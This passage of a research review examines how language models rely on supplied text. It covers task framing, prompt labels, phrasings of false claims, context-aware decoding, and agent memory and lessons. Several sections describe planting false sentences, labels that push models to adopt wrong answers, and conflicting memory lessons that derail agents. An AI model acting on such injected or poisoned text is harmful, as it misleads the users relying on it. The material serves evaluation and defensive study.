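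In Grok's results, fifty sentences alone changed as many answers as the full text did, and the text without them changed nearly as many or more. Either part was enough, so overdetermination seems to explain these results at least as well. A political book makes the same case repeatedly. At 20 words per sentence, an 80,000-word text has about 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 of them probably leaves plenty that support the same view. The smaller shift from related sentences alone, which suggested that the removed sentences had contributed, appears mainly in DeepSeek's results.

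Three texts and ten topics give only 30 answers per condition, so DeepSeek's fall from 16.7% to 10.0% is a difference of two answers, too small to settle much. The topics also seem unrepresentative, since Grok changed 90% of its answers here after reading the conservative texts but only 27.2% in the main experiment. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is an imperfect guide to relevance.

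Giving the model an equally long book on an unrelated subject would show how many answers change merely because it has read a lot of text. Masking 200 random sentences would show whether the related sentences matter more than others. The most informative test would reverse the claims in the related sentences and leave the rest of the book unchanged. If the model's opinions then moved in the opposite direction, those sentences must have had considerable influence. If its opinions still moved towards the book's original position, the rest of the text must have caused the shift.

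## What makes a model rely more or less on supplied text?

How much a model relies on supplied text depends partly on its training and its confidence in its own answer. It also depends on details that a developer can easily change, such as the instruction, the label above a passage, or the rule for choosing the next word. In some experiments, changing one of these details shifted the rate at which a model followed the same false sentence by more than 80 percentage points.

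### What the task asks for

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) tested the same facts in five kinds of task to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the conflict. They first found questions that each of six models answered consistently without help. For each question they had one passage that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that ejected boulders made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to an alien dance party.

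| Task | What the model has to do | Correct answer when the sources conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | The passage's |
| Passage only | Answer from the passage and ignore its own knowledge | The passage's |
| Memory only | Answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage | Its own |
| Both sources | Combine the passage with its own knowledge | Both, with an explanation |
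| Two passages | Answer from two passages that disagree | Both, with an explanation |

Models copied from a passage about equally well whether or not it contradicted their memory, and some copied slightly better from absurd passages. Contradiction lowered performance on the other tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its memory. When it had to answer from memory alone, it was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

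GPT-5.2 therefore made errors both when told to ignore its own knowledge and when told to ignore the passage. In each case, the source it was supposed to ignore still influenced its answers. Stronger or weaker wording changed the scores but not the order of the three kinds of passage.

The 33.7% is less serious than it looks, because the questions came from collections where more than one answer is acceptable. A model that switched to the plausible alternative broke the instruction but may still have given a defensible answer. The plausible passages also came from the original collections, whereas GPT-4o wrote the absurd ones, so style could explain some of the difference in their effects.

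Sun and colleagues also tried to make the plausible passages more persuasive, either by adding an explanation of why the model's answer was wrong or by repeating the passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation. Both helped on the passage-only task, and repetition often helped at least as much as the explanation. When two passages disagreed, a common error was to report only the answer that contradicted the model's own. This accounted for 23.1% of errors with the original passages, 23.2% with the explanation and 48.1% with the repetition. A model that weighed evidence well would have responded more to the explanation than to the repetition.

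A model judging another model's answer must also go only by the passage, and GPT-4o had trouble doing this. One passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. When asked whether a toothache can be treated at home, a model repeated this advice, and GPT-4o marked the response wrong even though it matched the expected answer, "yes". In a check of 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with a person less (κ = 0.79) than people agreed with each other (κ = 0.90). A corruption test with such a judge could miss cases where the model followed the false fact.

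### Three situations that studies mix together

Some studies find that models stubbornly keep their own answers, and others find that they readily accept a document's. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes much of this disagreement to studies having put models in three different situations, or "regimes", and makes a prediction for each:

- When a model sees only a document and a question, the quality of the document should matter most.
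- When the model's own answer is also in play, for example because it has just given it, the model should resist more on facts that it met often in training.
- When the instructions name the source to use, they should matter most and can reverse the other two effects.

The experiments used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page each month stood in for how often a model had met the fact. The "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of *Supercock*, a film by Gus Trikonis. These are the percentages of answers that followed the false sentence:

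| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | With an instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

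The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions. On the same subset, telling the models to use only the document made every model follow the sentence essentially every time.

The results fit the second and third predictions, though Gemini nearly always followed the false sentence, even on well-known facts. How the model's own answer was presented also mattered. Telling GPT-5.5 in the prompt that it had previously given a certain answer barely affected it, and it still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. It did so 84.0% of the time when the answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation.

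However, the prompts differed in more ways than were needed to test the theory. The version with an earlier turn also included the statement that a "new source disagrees", which alone could have made the models more careful. The instruction to use their own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, which means many of the false sentences contradicted answers that were already wrong. The first prediction remains untested here because every document was the same kind of blunt sentence. It is based on a comparison of older studies that also differed in other ways.

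GPT-5.5's near-perfect obedience seems inconsistent with GPT-5.2's poor results in *Task Matters*. The models differ, but the test materials may explain more of the gap. Answering from a one-sentence document that contains the answer is close to copying, and conflict with the model's knowledge barely affected copying in *Task Matters* either. The false answers were also picked at random from the right category, and some were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. GPT-5.2 was also much better at setting aside absurd claims than plausible ones.

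### One word in front of the passage

Developers often put a label such as "Reference:" or "Example:" in front of supplied text to keep a prompt tidy. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested whether the label affects the answer. They took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, picked one wrong option for each at random, and put a sentence above the question stating that this option was the answer. Only the label in front of the sentence changed. They measured how often each model adopted that option, and also asked every question without the sentence:

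| Model | Accuracy without the sentence | Adoption, no label | Adoption, "Instruction:" | Adoption, "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

The gap between the most and least effective labels ranged from 56 points for Llama to 84 for GPT-5.5. In a separate measurement on Qwen, taken before the model wrote anything, the wrong option was much more probable than the right one after the label "Instruction:" and much less probable after "Example:".

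Some of this is sensible, because a person who reads "Instruction: The answer is (B)" might reasonably answer B, and an example may have nothing to do with the question. But the label's meaning can't explain everything. Llama's adoption was highest, at 88.4%, with the made-up label "Zorple:". With GPT-5.5, "Reference:" raised adoption to 80.2%, but "Evidence:" left it at 71.6%, about the same as no label.

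Labels also affected one another. Putting "Reference:" inside an "Example:" lowered GPT-5.5's adoption from 82.6% to 28.2%, so the model wasn't just reacting to the word "Reference". An instruction to answer "based on the reference above" raised adoption to 99.6% for text labelled "Reference:" but only to 26.8% for text labelled "Example:".

Labels made the most difference when the supplied text simply stated the answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the wrong answer inside a short passage instead, GPT-5.5 adopted it 39.4% of the time with the label "Reference:" and 23.2% with "Example:", a gap of 16 points. On school arithmetic problems, which the model can solve itself, it never adopted the wrong answer from a misleading earlier solution. A label would probably matter less for the Tarnwick memo than for the bare statement "The ferry can dock", because the memo requires the model to compare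 two depths.

### How a user phrases a claim

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) also compared 19 ways users can state a belief. It put each of 3,458 false claims into all 19 forms, making 65,702 statements. For example, the claim that London is the capital of France could be a plain assertion, a command ("Remember that..."), hearsay, a guess ("might be"), baby talk or sarcasm. The study tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

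After each statement, Du and colleagues asked the model whether London was the capital of France and, separately, whether Paris was. They counted the model as following the user only if it answered yes for London and no for Paris, so that a tendency to answer "no" to everything would not count. They also dropped facts that a model got wrong without the statement, so each remaining statement contradicted a fact the model could answer correctly.

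Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority ranked significantly higher than chance across the models, and uncertain claims ranked significantly lower. It makes sense for models to give less weight to a claim containing "might be", but less sense to give more weight to "Just accept the goddamn truth", which contains no evidence. The result for authority is harder to judge because the sources in the published examples range from Wikipedia and an expert professor to "a random guy on the street". Testing these sources separately could show whether models respond to a source's reliability or merely to the words "according to".

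Following the user isn't always a mistake in this test. If someone writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether it is, "yes" is a reasonable answer within the supposition. The ranking shows which forms were consistently more persuasive, but not by how much.

Base models usually followed the false claims more often than their instruction-tuned versions did. Qwen3 8B was an exception, with a rate 10.6 points higher after instruction tuning. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the claims less often than smaller ones, while the instruction-tuned Qwen models followed them at a high rate at every size.

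### Amplifying the effect of a passage

A developer can also increase a model's reliance on supplied text without changing the prompt or the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which changes how the software picks each next token. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Context-aware decoding works as follows:

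1. Compute the logits with the passage and the question in the input.
2. Compute them again with only the question.
3. For each token, calculate (1 + a) × (logit with the passage) − a × (logit without it).
4. Turn the results into probabilities and pick a token.
5. Add that token to both inputs and repeat.

The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

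In their example, a passage lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the question is how many it has won. An early LLaMA model answered "Two", which had been correct before 2022. Suppose that "Two" and "Three" are the only possible tokens, with these invented logits:

| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 3 | 2 |
| Without the passage | 4 | 1 |
| Adjusted, a = 1 | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 | 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 |

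The passage raised the probability of "Three", but only to 27%. Amplifying the passage's effect raises it to 73%. With a = 0.5, both adjusted logits are 2.5, so the model is equally likely to pick either answer.

The method raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy on passages with swapped answers from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been trained on similar questions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the unedited passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

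### The cost with irrelevant or familiar text

Irrelevant text affects the logits, partly through contextual entrainment, and the formula amplifies that effect. Suppose a model reads that Paris is part of France and must then name the country that Tokyo is in. Its logits might be 5 for "Japan" and 0 for "France" without the irrelevant sentence, and 4 and 2 with it. Ordinary decoding still favours "Japan". With a = 1, the adjusted logits are 3 for "Japan" and 4 for "France", so the amplification causes an error.

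In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of drawback in seven techniques for changing how models use context, which they tested on 11 models. Each model got relevant passages, passages that contradicted its knowledge, and irrelevant passages. With an irrelevant passage, a model succeeded if it gave the same answer as it had without any passage, even if that answer was wrong.

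No technique worked best for every kind of passage. One method switched off attention heads that retrieve what the model learned in training. It helped when passages contradicted the model's knowledge but did much worse with irrelevant passages. CUB also tested adaptive contrastive decoding, a relative of context-aware decoding designed to resist irrelevant text, but didn't test plain context-aware decoding. The adaptive method did well with irrelevant passages and worse with contradictory ones. Averaged over all kinds of passage, the gains and losses nearly cancelled on the two more realistic datasets.

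These are three of the best combinations on one of those datasets, which uses real search questions and Wikipedia passages:

| Model and technique | Follows relevant passages | Keeps its answer despite irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, extra training on mixed passages | 74.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen 32B Instruct, adaptive contrastive decoding | 67.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct, separate checks of relevance and faithfulness | 59.1% | 73.3% |

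The table compares different models as well as different techniques, so it doesn't isolate what each technique contributes. The irrelevant passages were also hard to tell apart from the relevant one, because they came from the same Wikipedia page. On the other realistic dataset, irrelevant passages made up only 0.4% of the test, or about 17 examples, too few to say much about how well the models resist irrelevant text.

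CUB also shows how a simple test can exaggerate a technique's benefits. When the supplied text was a single false sentence, three of the techniques brought nearly every model to a perfect score. They helped far less on the more realistic passages.

Amplification can also make answers wrong when the passage is relevant and true. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives the example of a question asking who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*. The passage lists "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with ordinary decoding but answered "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding. The actor's name was already likely without the passage, so the passage raised its probability only a little. It raised the probability of the character's name much more, and context-aware decoding amplifies whichever words the passage boosts most.

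Lee and colleagues noticed that removing the passage also means removing the instruction to use it. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, separates the two. One comparison keeps the passage but reverses the instruction, so that it says to ignore the passage. The other keeps the instruction but substitutes a passage from another question. The score for each token is:

s = ℓ + γ_D (ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E (ℓ − ℓ_E)

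Here ℓ is the token's log-probability with the normal prompt, ℓ_D with the reversed instruction, and ℓ_E with the other passage. The amplification strengths were γ_D = 1 for the instruction and γ_E = 0.5 for the passage. Lee and colleagues amplified the instruction more because its effect was more concentrated on false passages. When they replaced false passages with the true originals, the instruction's median effect fell by 59% and the passage's by 31%.

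On average across six models, the scores were:

| Decoding | False passages | True passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Factorized | 67.4 | 75.5 |

When passages were true, context-aware decoding gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that ordinary decoding got right, compared with 3.7% for the factorized method. The factorized method takes about three times as long as ordinary decoding. When the instructions asked for "unknown" if a passage lacked the answer, the factorized method raised the share of "unknown" replies to such passages from 44.1% to 50.0%. Lee and colleagues left passages on unrelated subjects for later work, so their results don't show that the method avoids the trade-off in CUB.

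### Learning to look things up

The methods above adjust a model that is already trained. Training itself can also change how much a model relies on supplied text. Preference training, for example, makes summaries of unwelcome claims less faithful. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) inserted search queries and retrieved results into ordinary documents during pretraining. The model had to predict the queries and the original text but not the results, so it learned to use the results to predict what came next.

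They trained models with 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters in this way and compared them with conventional models of the same size that used about the same amount of computation. To test reliance on evidence, they took 1,000 facts from the training documents and had another model edit the retrieved evidence to support a false value. For example, the evidence might put Albert Einstein's birth in 1889 instead of 1879. They then calculated:

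log P(original value) − log P(false value)

A positive number means the model favours the original value. True evidence raised this number and false evidence lowered it, and both effects were larger for the search-trained models than for the conventional ones. On eight collections of questions, the search-trained models also gave the answer in the evidence more often, especially when the evidence was false. The difference persisted after both kinds of model were trained further on many search examples.

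One possible reason is that the search-trained models recall fewer facts from training. They did worse without evidence, and models generally follow a document more when they recall the relevant facts poorly. Retrieved text used part of the training computation, so the largest search-trained model processed 64.0 billion tokens of original documents, while its conventional counterpart processed 99.8 billion. Comparing the models only on facts that both recall equally well would show whether search training also makes a model better at using evidence.

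Greater reliance wasn't always more useful. Ponkshe and colleagues trained one small model on search results that always contained the needed fact. It relied heavily on those results and predicted text very well when it had them. With ordinary search results, it answered 9.7% of the simpler questions correctly, compared with 12.2% for a model trained on imperfect results. Training on results that sometimes don't help may teach a model when to use them, which is closer to treating them as evidence.

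### What a score describes

These effects are large enough to change which of two models seems to depend more on its context. When the models had first given their own answers, DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence 53% of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 84% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, DeepSeek followed it 71% of the time and GPT-5.5 6%. Labels can also reverse the order of two models. GPT-5.5 adopted wrong answers more often than Llama 3 8B after "Instruction:" (95.6% and 85.4%) but less often after "Example:" (11.4% and 32.0%).

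A score from the test with central and peripheral facts therefore belongs to a model together with its task, prompt and decoding method. The decoding method can raise the score without making the model any better at recognising what matters. Let w be the logit of "yes" with the original Tarnwick memo, w′ the logit with an edited memo, and n the logit without a memo. Under context-aware decoding, the edit changes the adjusted logit by:

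[(1 + a)w′ − an] − [(1 + a)w − an] = (1 + a)(w′ − w)

With a = 1, every edit has twice the effect on the logits, whether it changes the harbour's depth or the café's opening year. The difference between the effects of editing central and peripheral facts doubles too, although the model distinguishes these facts no better than before.

To check a product, the tester should use the product's exact instructions, labels, decoding settings and method of inserting documents into the prompt. To compare models, the tester needs to repeat the test with several labels and instructions and report each result separately. Averaging GPT-5.5's results for "Instruction:" and "Example:", for instance, would give an adoption rate of about 54%, which the model did not show with either label.

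## Do agents use the memories and summaries they are given?

Agents depend heavily on detailed records of past tasks and on their own notes about the current one. General lessons from past tasks often seem to matter less, but agents sometimes follow them, including ones that recommend the wrong action.

An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching for a page, and reads the result, until it finishes the task. The model doesn't remember earlier tasks, so other software saves text about them, selects what looks relevant to a new task, often by similarity, and inserts it into the model's input.

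Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, distinguish two kinds of stored text. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of what an agent did and saw. Condensed experience consists of lessons a model has written from such records. In one raw record, an agent works out whether Fleetwood Sheppard or George William Whitaker died first. It searches for each man, finds that they died in 1698 and 1916, and answers "Fleetwood Sheppard". A condensed lesson for similar questions is to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous. An agent can copy the pattern in the record, but it has to work out when the lesson applies.

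Agents can also introduce errors when they write lessons from past work. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started with 19 grid-pattern puzzles, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the wording of the lessons must have affected its answers.

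Most systems insert experience either once at the start of a task or at every step. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose when to request it, which generally worked better than either approach. Withholding the experience when agents asked for it lowered their success, and supplying it at random points helped less than supplying it on request.

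### Damaging the records and the lessons

In their first study, Zhao's group tested four agent frameworks with 13 models. ExpeL prepares records and lessons in advance, and Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory as it works. ReasoningBank stores only lessons, and G-Memory shares records and lessons among several agents. The nine test environments included questions about general knowledge and science, mathematics, shopping and other web tasks, and a simulated household called ALFWorld. These were the edits:

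| Edit | Records | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Heading kept, content removed | Heading kept, content removed |
| Shuffle | Steps put in random order | – |
| Irrelevant | Records from unrelated tasks | General statements on another subject |
| Corrupt | – | Error tags in place of some words |
| Filler | – | Strings of symbols |

The researchers then compared success rates. Here are some results for G-Memory on ALFWorld's 134 tasks:

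| Model | Edit | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Irrelevant records in place of those supplied by people | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | Agent's own records emptied | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | Lessons replaced with symbols | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Agent's own records shuffled | 75.4% | 47.0% |

The Qwen agents completed 41 fewer tasks when given irrelevant records, but only one fewer when given meaningless lessons. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference in most of the action tasks, and it persisted in larger models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used ExpeL on 100 questions that required several facts, it scored 53% with the original lessons and between 47% and 56% with damaged ones.

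The detailed records might have made the lessons unnecessary, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which has no such records. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. But success changed little, and sometimes rose slightly, when they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant statements or symbols. They suggest that the agent benefited from the presence or format of a block of text rather than from its content.

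### Were the edits equally severe?

Editing the records was probably more harmful than editing the lessons. In the printed example of an irrelevant record, an agent is asked where Clara Novello's father was born. It searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that copied this pattern would do badly. In the shuffled example, the final answer comes before the first search. By contrast, one of the irrelevant lessons is "Literature contains various genres and styles", which includes no instruction that could cause an agent to make a mistake.

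The corrupted lessons also still contained most of their advice. One still included advice to look up a person's exact name when search results conflict, with error tags scattered through the sentence. A capable reader could ignore the tags and follow the advice, so an unchanged success rate after this edit doesn't show that the agent ignored the lesson. Replacing all the lessons with symbols is a better test, and its result suggests that their content added little. None of the printed examples contradicts a lesson. A more direct test would compare a true lesson, a false one and no lesson, much as Srivastava compared each stored memory with an altered version and with no memory.

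### A stable success rate can hide changed behaviour

An agent's success rate can stay the same after an edit if new failures and new successes cancel out, as can happen with accuracy on exam questions. Even when the agent completes the same tasks, it may take different steps.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured new successes and new failures separately:

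Gain = P(success with memory | failure without memory)

Regression = P(failure with memory | success without memory)

Each task was classified by whether the agent succeeded in most of three runs without memory. When run again without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved, so some regression is due to chance. An experiment on agents needs this baseline for the same reason the Tarnwick test repeats the original memo.

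Lee and colleagues also examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without memory. An LLM judge attributed 184 of these failures (52%) to the agent following a stored item. In 70 cases, the item was wrong. For instance, according to one ALFWorld rule, a task involving a lamp was complete once the object was beside the lit lamp, but the record the rule was based on contradicted this.

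Agents did better when they had access to the original records. The average score across eight groups of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone, and 90.2 when the agent could also open the record behind each lesson and had instructions to check it. Regression fell from 6.5% with lessons alone to 4.5% with the records.

### Three explanations for the weak effect of lessons

Zhao and colleagues first suggest that many lessons are too vague or don't fit the task. They examined web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. With two Qwen models, lessons caused 61% to 87% of these failures, depending on the website, by distracting the agent from its goal. This suggests that lessons can be poor, but it is odd evidence that agents ignore them, because the lessons apparently changed what the agent did in these cases.

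In one example, a customer asks about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. With lessons, the agent cites one that advises against opening an order's details if the total is already visible. It reports $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022, which counts as a failure. Without lessons, it opens a different order and reports $365.42, which counts as a success. But that second order is dated May 2023 in another example in the same paper, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. The "success" label looks wrong, although the lesson clearly affected the agent's choice.

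Vagueness also doesn't explain why larger models remained insensitive, because in ExpeL each model writes its own lessons, and a better model should write better ones.

The second explanation is that models favour nearby text, especially the steps they have just taken. The researchers estimated the influence of each part of the input using gradients, which indicate how much a small change in a word's internal representation would affect the output. Lessons scored low, records scored higher, and the current task's own steps dominated in the model's later layers.

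However, they calculated these scores only for the agent's last action. If a lesson had led the agent to a particular page ten steps earlier, much of its influence would appear in the current task's steps by then. They also averaged the scores over all the words in each part, which could hide the effect of a single decisive sentence in a long list of advice. Calculating the scores at every step, and moving the lessons closer to the current task, would test this explanation better.

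Finally, agents may not need experience for tasks they can already do. On two collections of 100 questions each, Qwen3 32B scored 62% and 48% with the original experience, and no edit to the records or lessons changed either score by more than 5 points. This only partly fits the explanation, because the model failed about half of the harder questions. A record of how an agent looked up one person may not contain the facts needed for a question about another. The explanation also can't account for ALFWorld, where the same agents needed the records but not the lessons.

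### Agents trained to keep notes

Notes about the current task had a clearer effect in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026). Luo, Mao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on shopping, programming, online research and machine-learning tasks. These tasks can be too long for the model's input, so the software clears the input from time to time, and the agent must save its notes in files before that happens.

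To test whether the notes mattered, the researchers stopped the agent just after the first clearing and made three copies of the situation that differed only in the notes. One copy kept the agent's notes, one had blank files, and one had notes of similar length from another task of the same type. Compared with keeping the notes, blank files lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and another task's notes lowered it by 11.5.

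Training may partly explain why these results differ from those for the lessons in the earlier experiments. The agent was rewarded for completing tasks, which often required information from before the clearing. Its average success rate was 17.4% before any training and 54.4% after full training, but 21.1% when Luo and colleagues stopped the model from learning directly from its memory actions. The model apparently had to practise writing and reading notes to benefit from them.

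The content of the notes probably mattered as well. Blanking the files lowered success by 29.4 points in shopping and by an average of 9.0 points in the other three environments. In shopping, the record of earlier purchases disappears between sessions unless the agent writes it down, and a model can't guess which items a customer has already bought. Edited code in a programming task, by contrast, stays on the disk when the notes are blank. A model might also follow a lesson such as "check the exact name" without a note.

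The study doesn't separate these two causes. Blanking an untrained model's notes would show how much depends on training, and giving the trained model general lessons would show how much depends on content. The edits also removed or replaced whole files, so they don't show whether the agent relies on a particular fact in its notes. Changing only "the tests failed" to "the tests passed" would test this.

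### When a lesson recommends the wrong action

*The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) gave agents lessons that contradicted the correct approach. For a task about reviewing a product, the helpful lesson was to open the product's page and click "Write a Review". The conflicting lesson was to start from the account dashboard and avoid the product page, on the grounds that its form often fails to load. Both kinds of lesson had the same format and nearly the same average length.

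The researchers split the effect into three stages. Entry is whether the lesson changes the agent's first action, propagation is whether the change continues to affect later actions, and recovery is whether the agent gets back on course.

The test of entry used 77 web tasks, with an LLM judge deciding whether the agent's first action followed the conflicting lesson. Across five models, the first action followed it 63% to 72% of the time. The test of propagation compared showing the lesson only at the first step with showing it at every step. For Qwen3.5 27B, showing it at every step lowered success by 20.8 points, about 2.4 times the drop from showing it only at the first step.

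After a conflicting lesson changed what they did, the two Qwen models recovered, meaning they later matched an action from their run without memory, about 13% of the time. Two Gemma models did so more than 30% of the time. In all 77 tasks, memory had already changed the outcome for at least one of the Qwen models, so these effects are probably larger than usual. On the full set of 684 tasks, automatically generated and retrieved lessons changed the Qwen models' success by at most 2.3 points in either direction.

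Chen and colleagues therefore built another 231 tasks, each with a tempting wrong route. These are the success rates when a lesson appeared at every step:

| Model | No lesson | Conflicting lesson | Lesson from another task | Helpful lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.8% | 1.3% | 8.2% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.5% | 1.3% | 23.8% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 42.0% |
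| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | 6.9% | 31.2% | 62.3% |

The lesson from another task made little difference, while the conflicting one caused most attempts that would have succeeded to fail. This is close to the pattern that the test with central and peripheral facts is meant to detect, and it appeared with short, condensed lessons. The weak effects that Zhao's group found may therefore reflect their edits and the vagueness of their lessons as much as condensed text in general.

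Moving the lesson from the start of the input to the bottom of each page description changed the damage by no more than half a point in the three models tested. But it reduced the benefit of helpful lessons, from 30.7 points to 14.7 for Qwen3.5 27B. If models simply favoured nearby text, both the damage and the benefit should have grown.

On these tasks, the three open-weight models returned to an action from their original route in 45% to 61% of cases but completed only 1.3% of tasks. Some mistakes, such as submitting the wrong form, can't be undone. The original route also usually failed, so returning to it was a weak form of recovery.

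Chen and colleagues emphasise that stronger agents lose more percentage points of success, but a model that succeeds 10.8% of the time can lose at most 10.8 points. As a share of their original success, the Qwen models lost more (88% and 94%) than Gemini, the strongest model (79%). Warning Qwen3.5 27B to verify the lesson before acting reduced the damage by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the gain from helpful lessons by 11.0 points.

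### Notes about people

Notes about a person are another kind of stored context. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether such notes help a model imitate someone. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. They then gave a model the same comments and a description of each person, including their initial opinion, and asked it to predict the person's final opinion.

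For three models, the researchers repeated the experiment without the person's demographic details, personality traits or both. The descriptions still included the initial opinion and how familiar the person was with the topic. The table shows the average human answer minus the average prediction, on a five-point scale:

| Details left out | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
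| None | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
| Demographics | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| Personality | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Both | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Leaving out these details had no consistent effect on accuracy. That may be appropriate, because they were also weak predictors of how the real people changed their minds. Initial opinions mattered far more. When six models had to guess those opinions from the other details, the final opinions of all six differed systematically from the human ones.

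The averages don't show whether individual predictions changed. With the full description, GPT-5 mini's average difference was only 0.011 because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but its predictions were still wrong by 0.82 points on average. Some models also seem to have used the details. For example, ethnicity and education helped predict the opinion changes that GPT-5.2 simulated, but not those of the people it was imitating. With so many details tested, a few of these associations could be due to chance.

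Omitting a detail can show whether it improves the result, given the rest of the description, but not how the model would respond to a different value. Without a person's age, a model may infer it from their job or assume a typical adult, so the prediction may stay the same even if the model used the age when it was given. Changing the age from 24 to 71 would test its influence more directly, although the researcher would need to know how age should affect the answer. The expected effect of changing the initial opinion is clearer. If someone's notes change from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a model that uses them should usually predict a final opinion closer to disagreement.

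## Is greater sensitivity to supplied evidence always better?

Greater sensitivity to supplied text is not always better, because the right response depends on the task and the text's reliability. A model may need to report a document's contents, reach a true conclusion, or help someone act safely. When the document is false, these aims require different responses, which a single sensitivity score can't distinguish.

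Suppose a misprinted pharmacy leaflet gives the maximum dose of a medicine as 40 tablets a day instead of 4:

| Task | Good response |
|---|---|
| Summarise the leaflet | It gives the maximum as 40 tablets a day |
| Find the true maximum | Probably 4, because 40 looks like a misprint |
| Advise a patient who has the leaflet | Take no more than 4, and ask a pharmacist about the leaflet |

A summary that silently corrected the number would hide the misprint from whoever has to fix it. Similarly, Zahraei and colleagues argue that a program extracting information from clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reported, even if they conflict with medical knowledge. But repeating the 40 to a patient could be fatal.

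Acting on a conclusion can also be unsafe even when the conclusion is probably true. If the leaflet said 6 tablets, a model might assign a 90% probability to the maximum having been raised to 6. It would be right to conclude that the maximum is probably 6, but a 10% chance of an overdose is still a good reason to ask a pharmacist before taking 6.

If a tester changes a dose in the supplied text from 4 to 40, a model summarizing the text should report 40, but a model giving advice should not change the dose it recommends. A model that repeats 40 in both tasks would look the most sensitive, though its advice would be wrong. Instructions and labels can help the model identify its task, but they can also change its answer when they shouldn't.

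### Clinical trials of poisons and bowling balls

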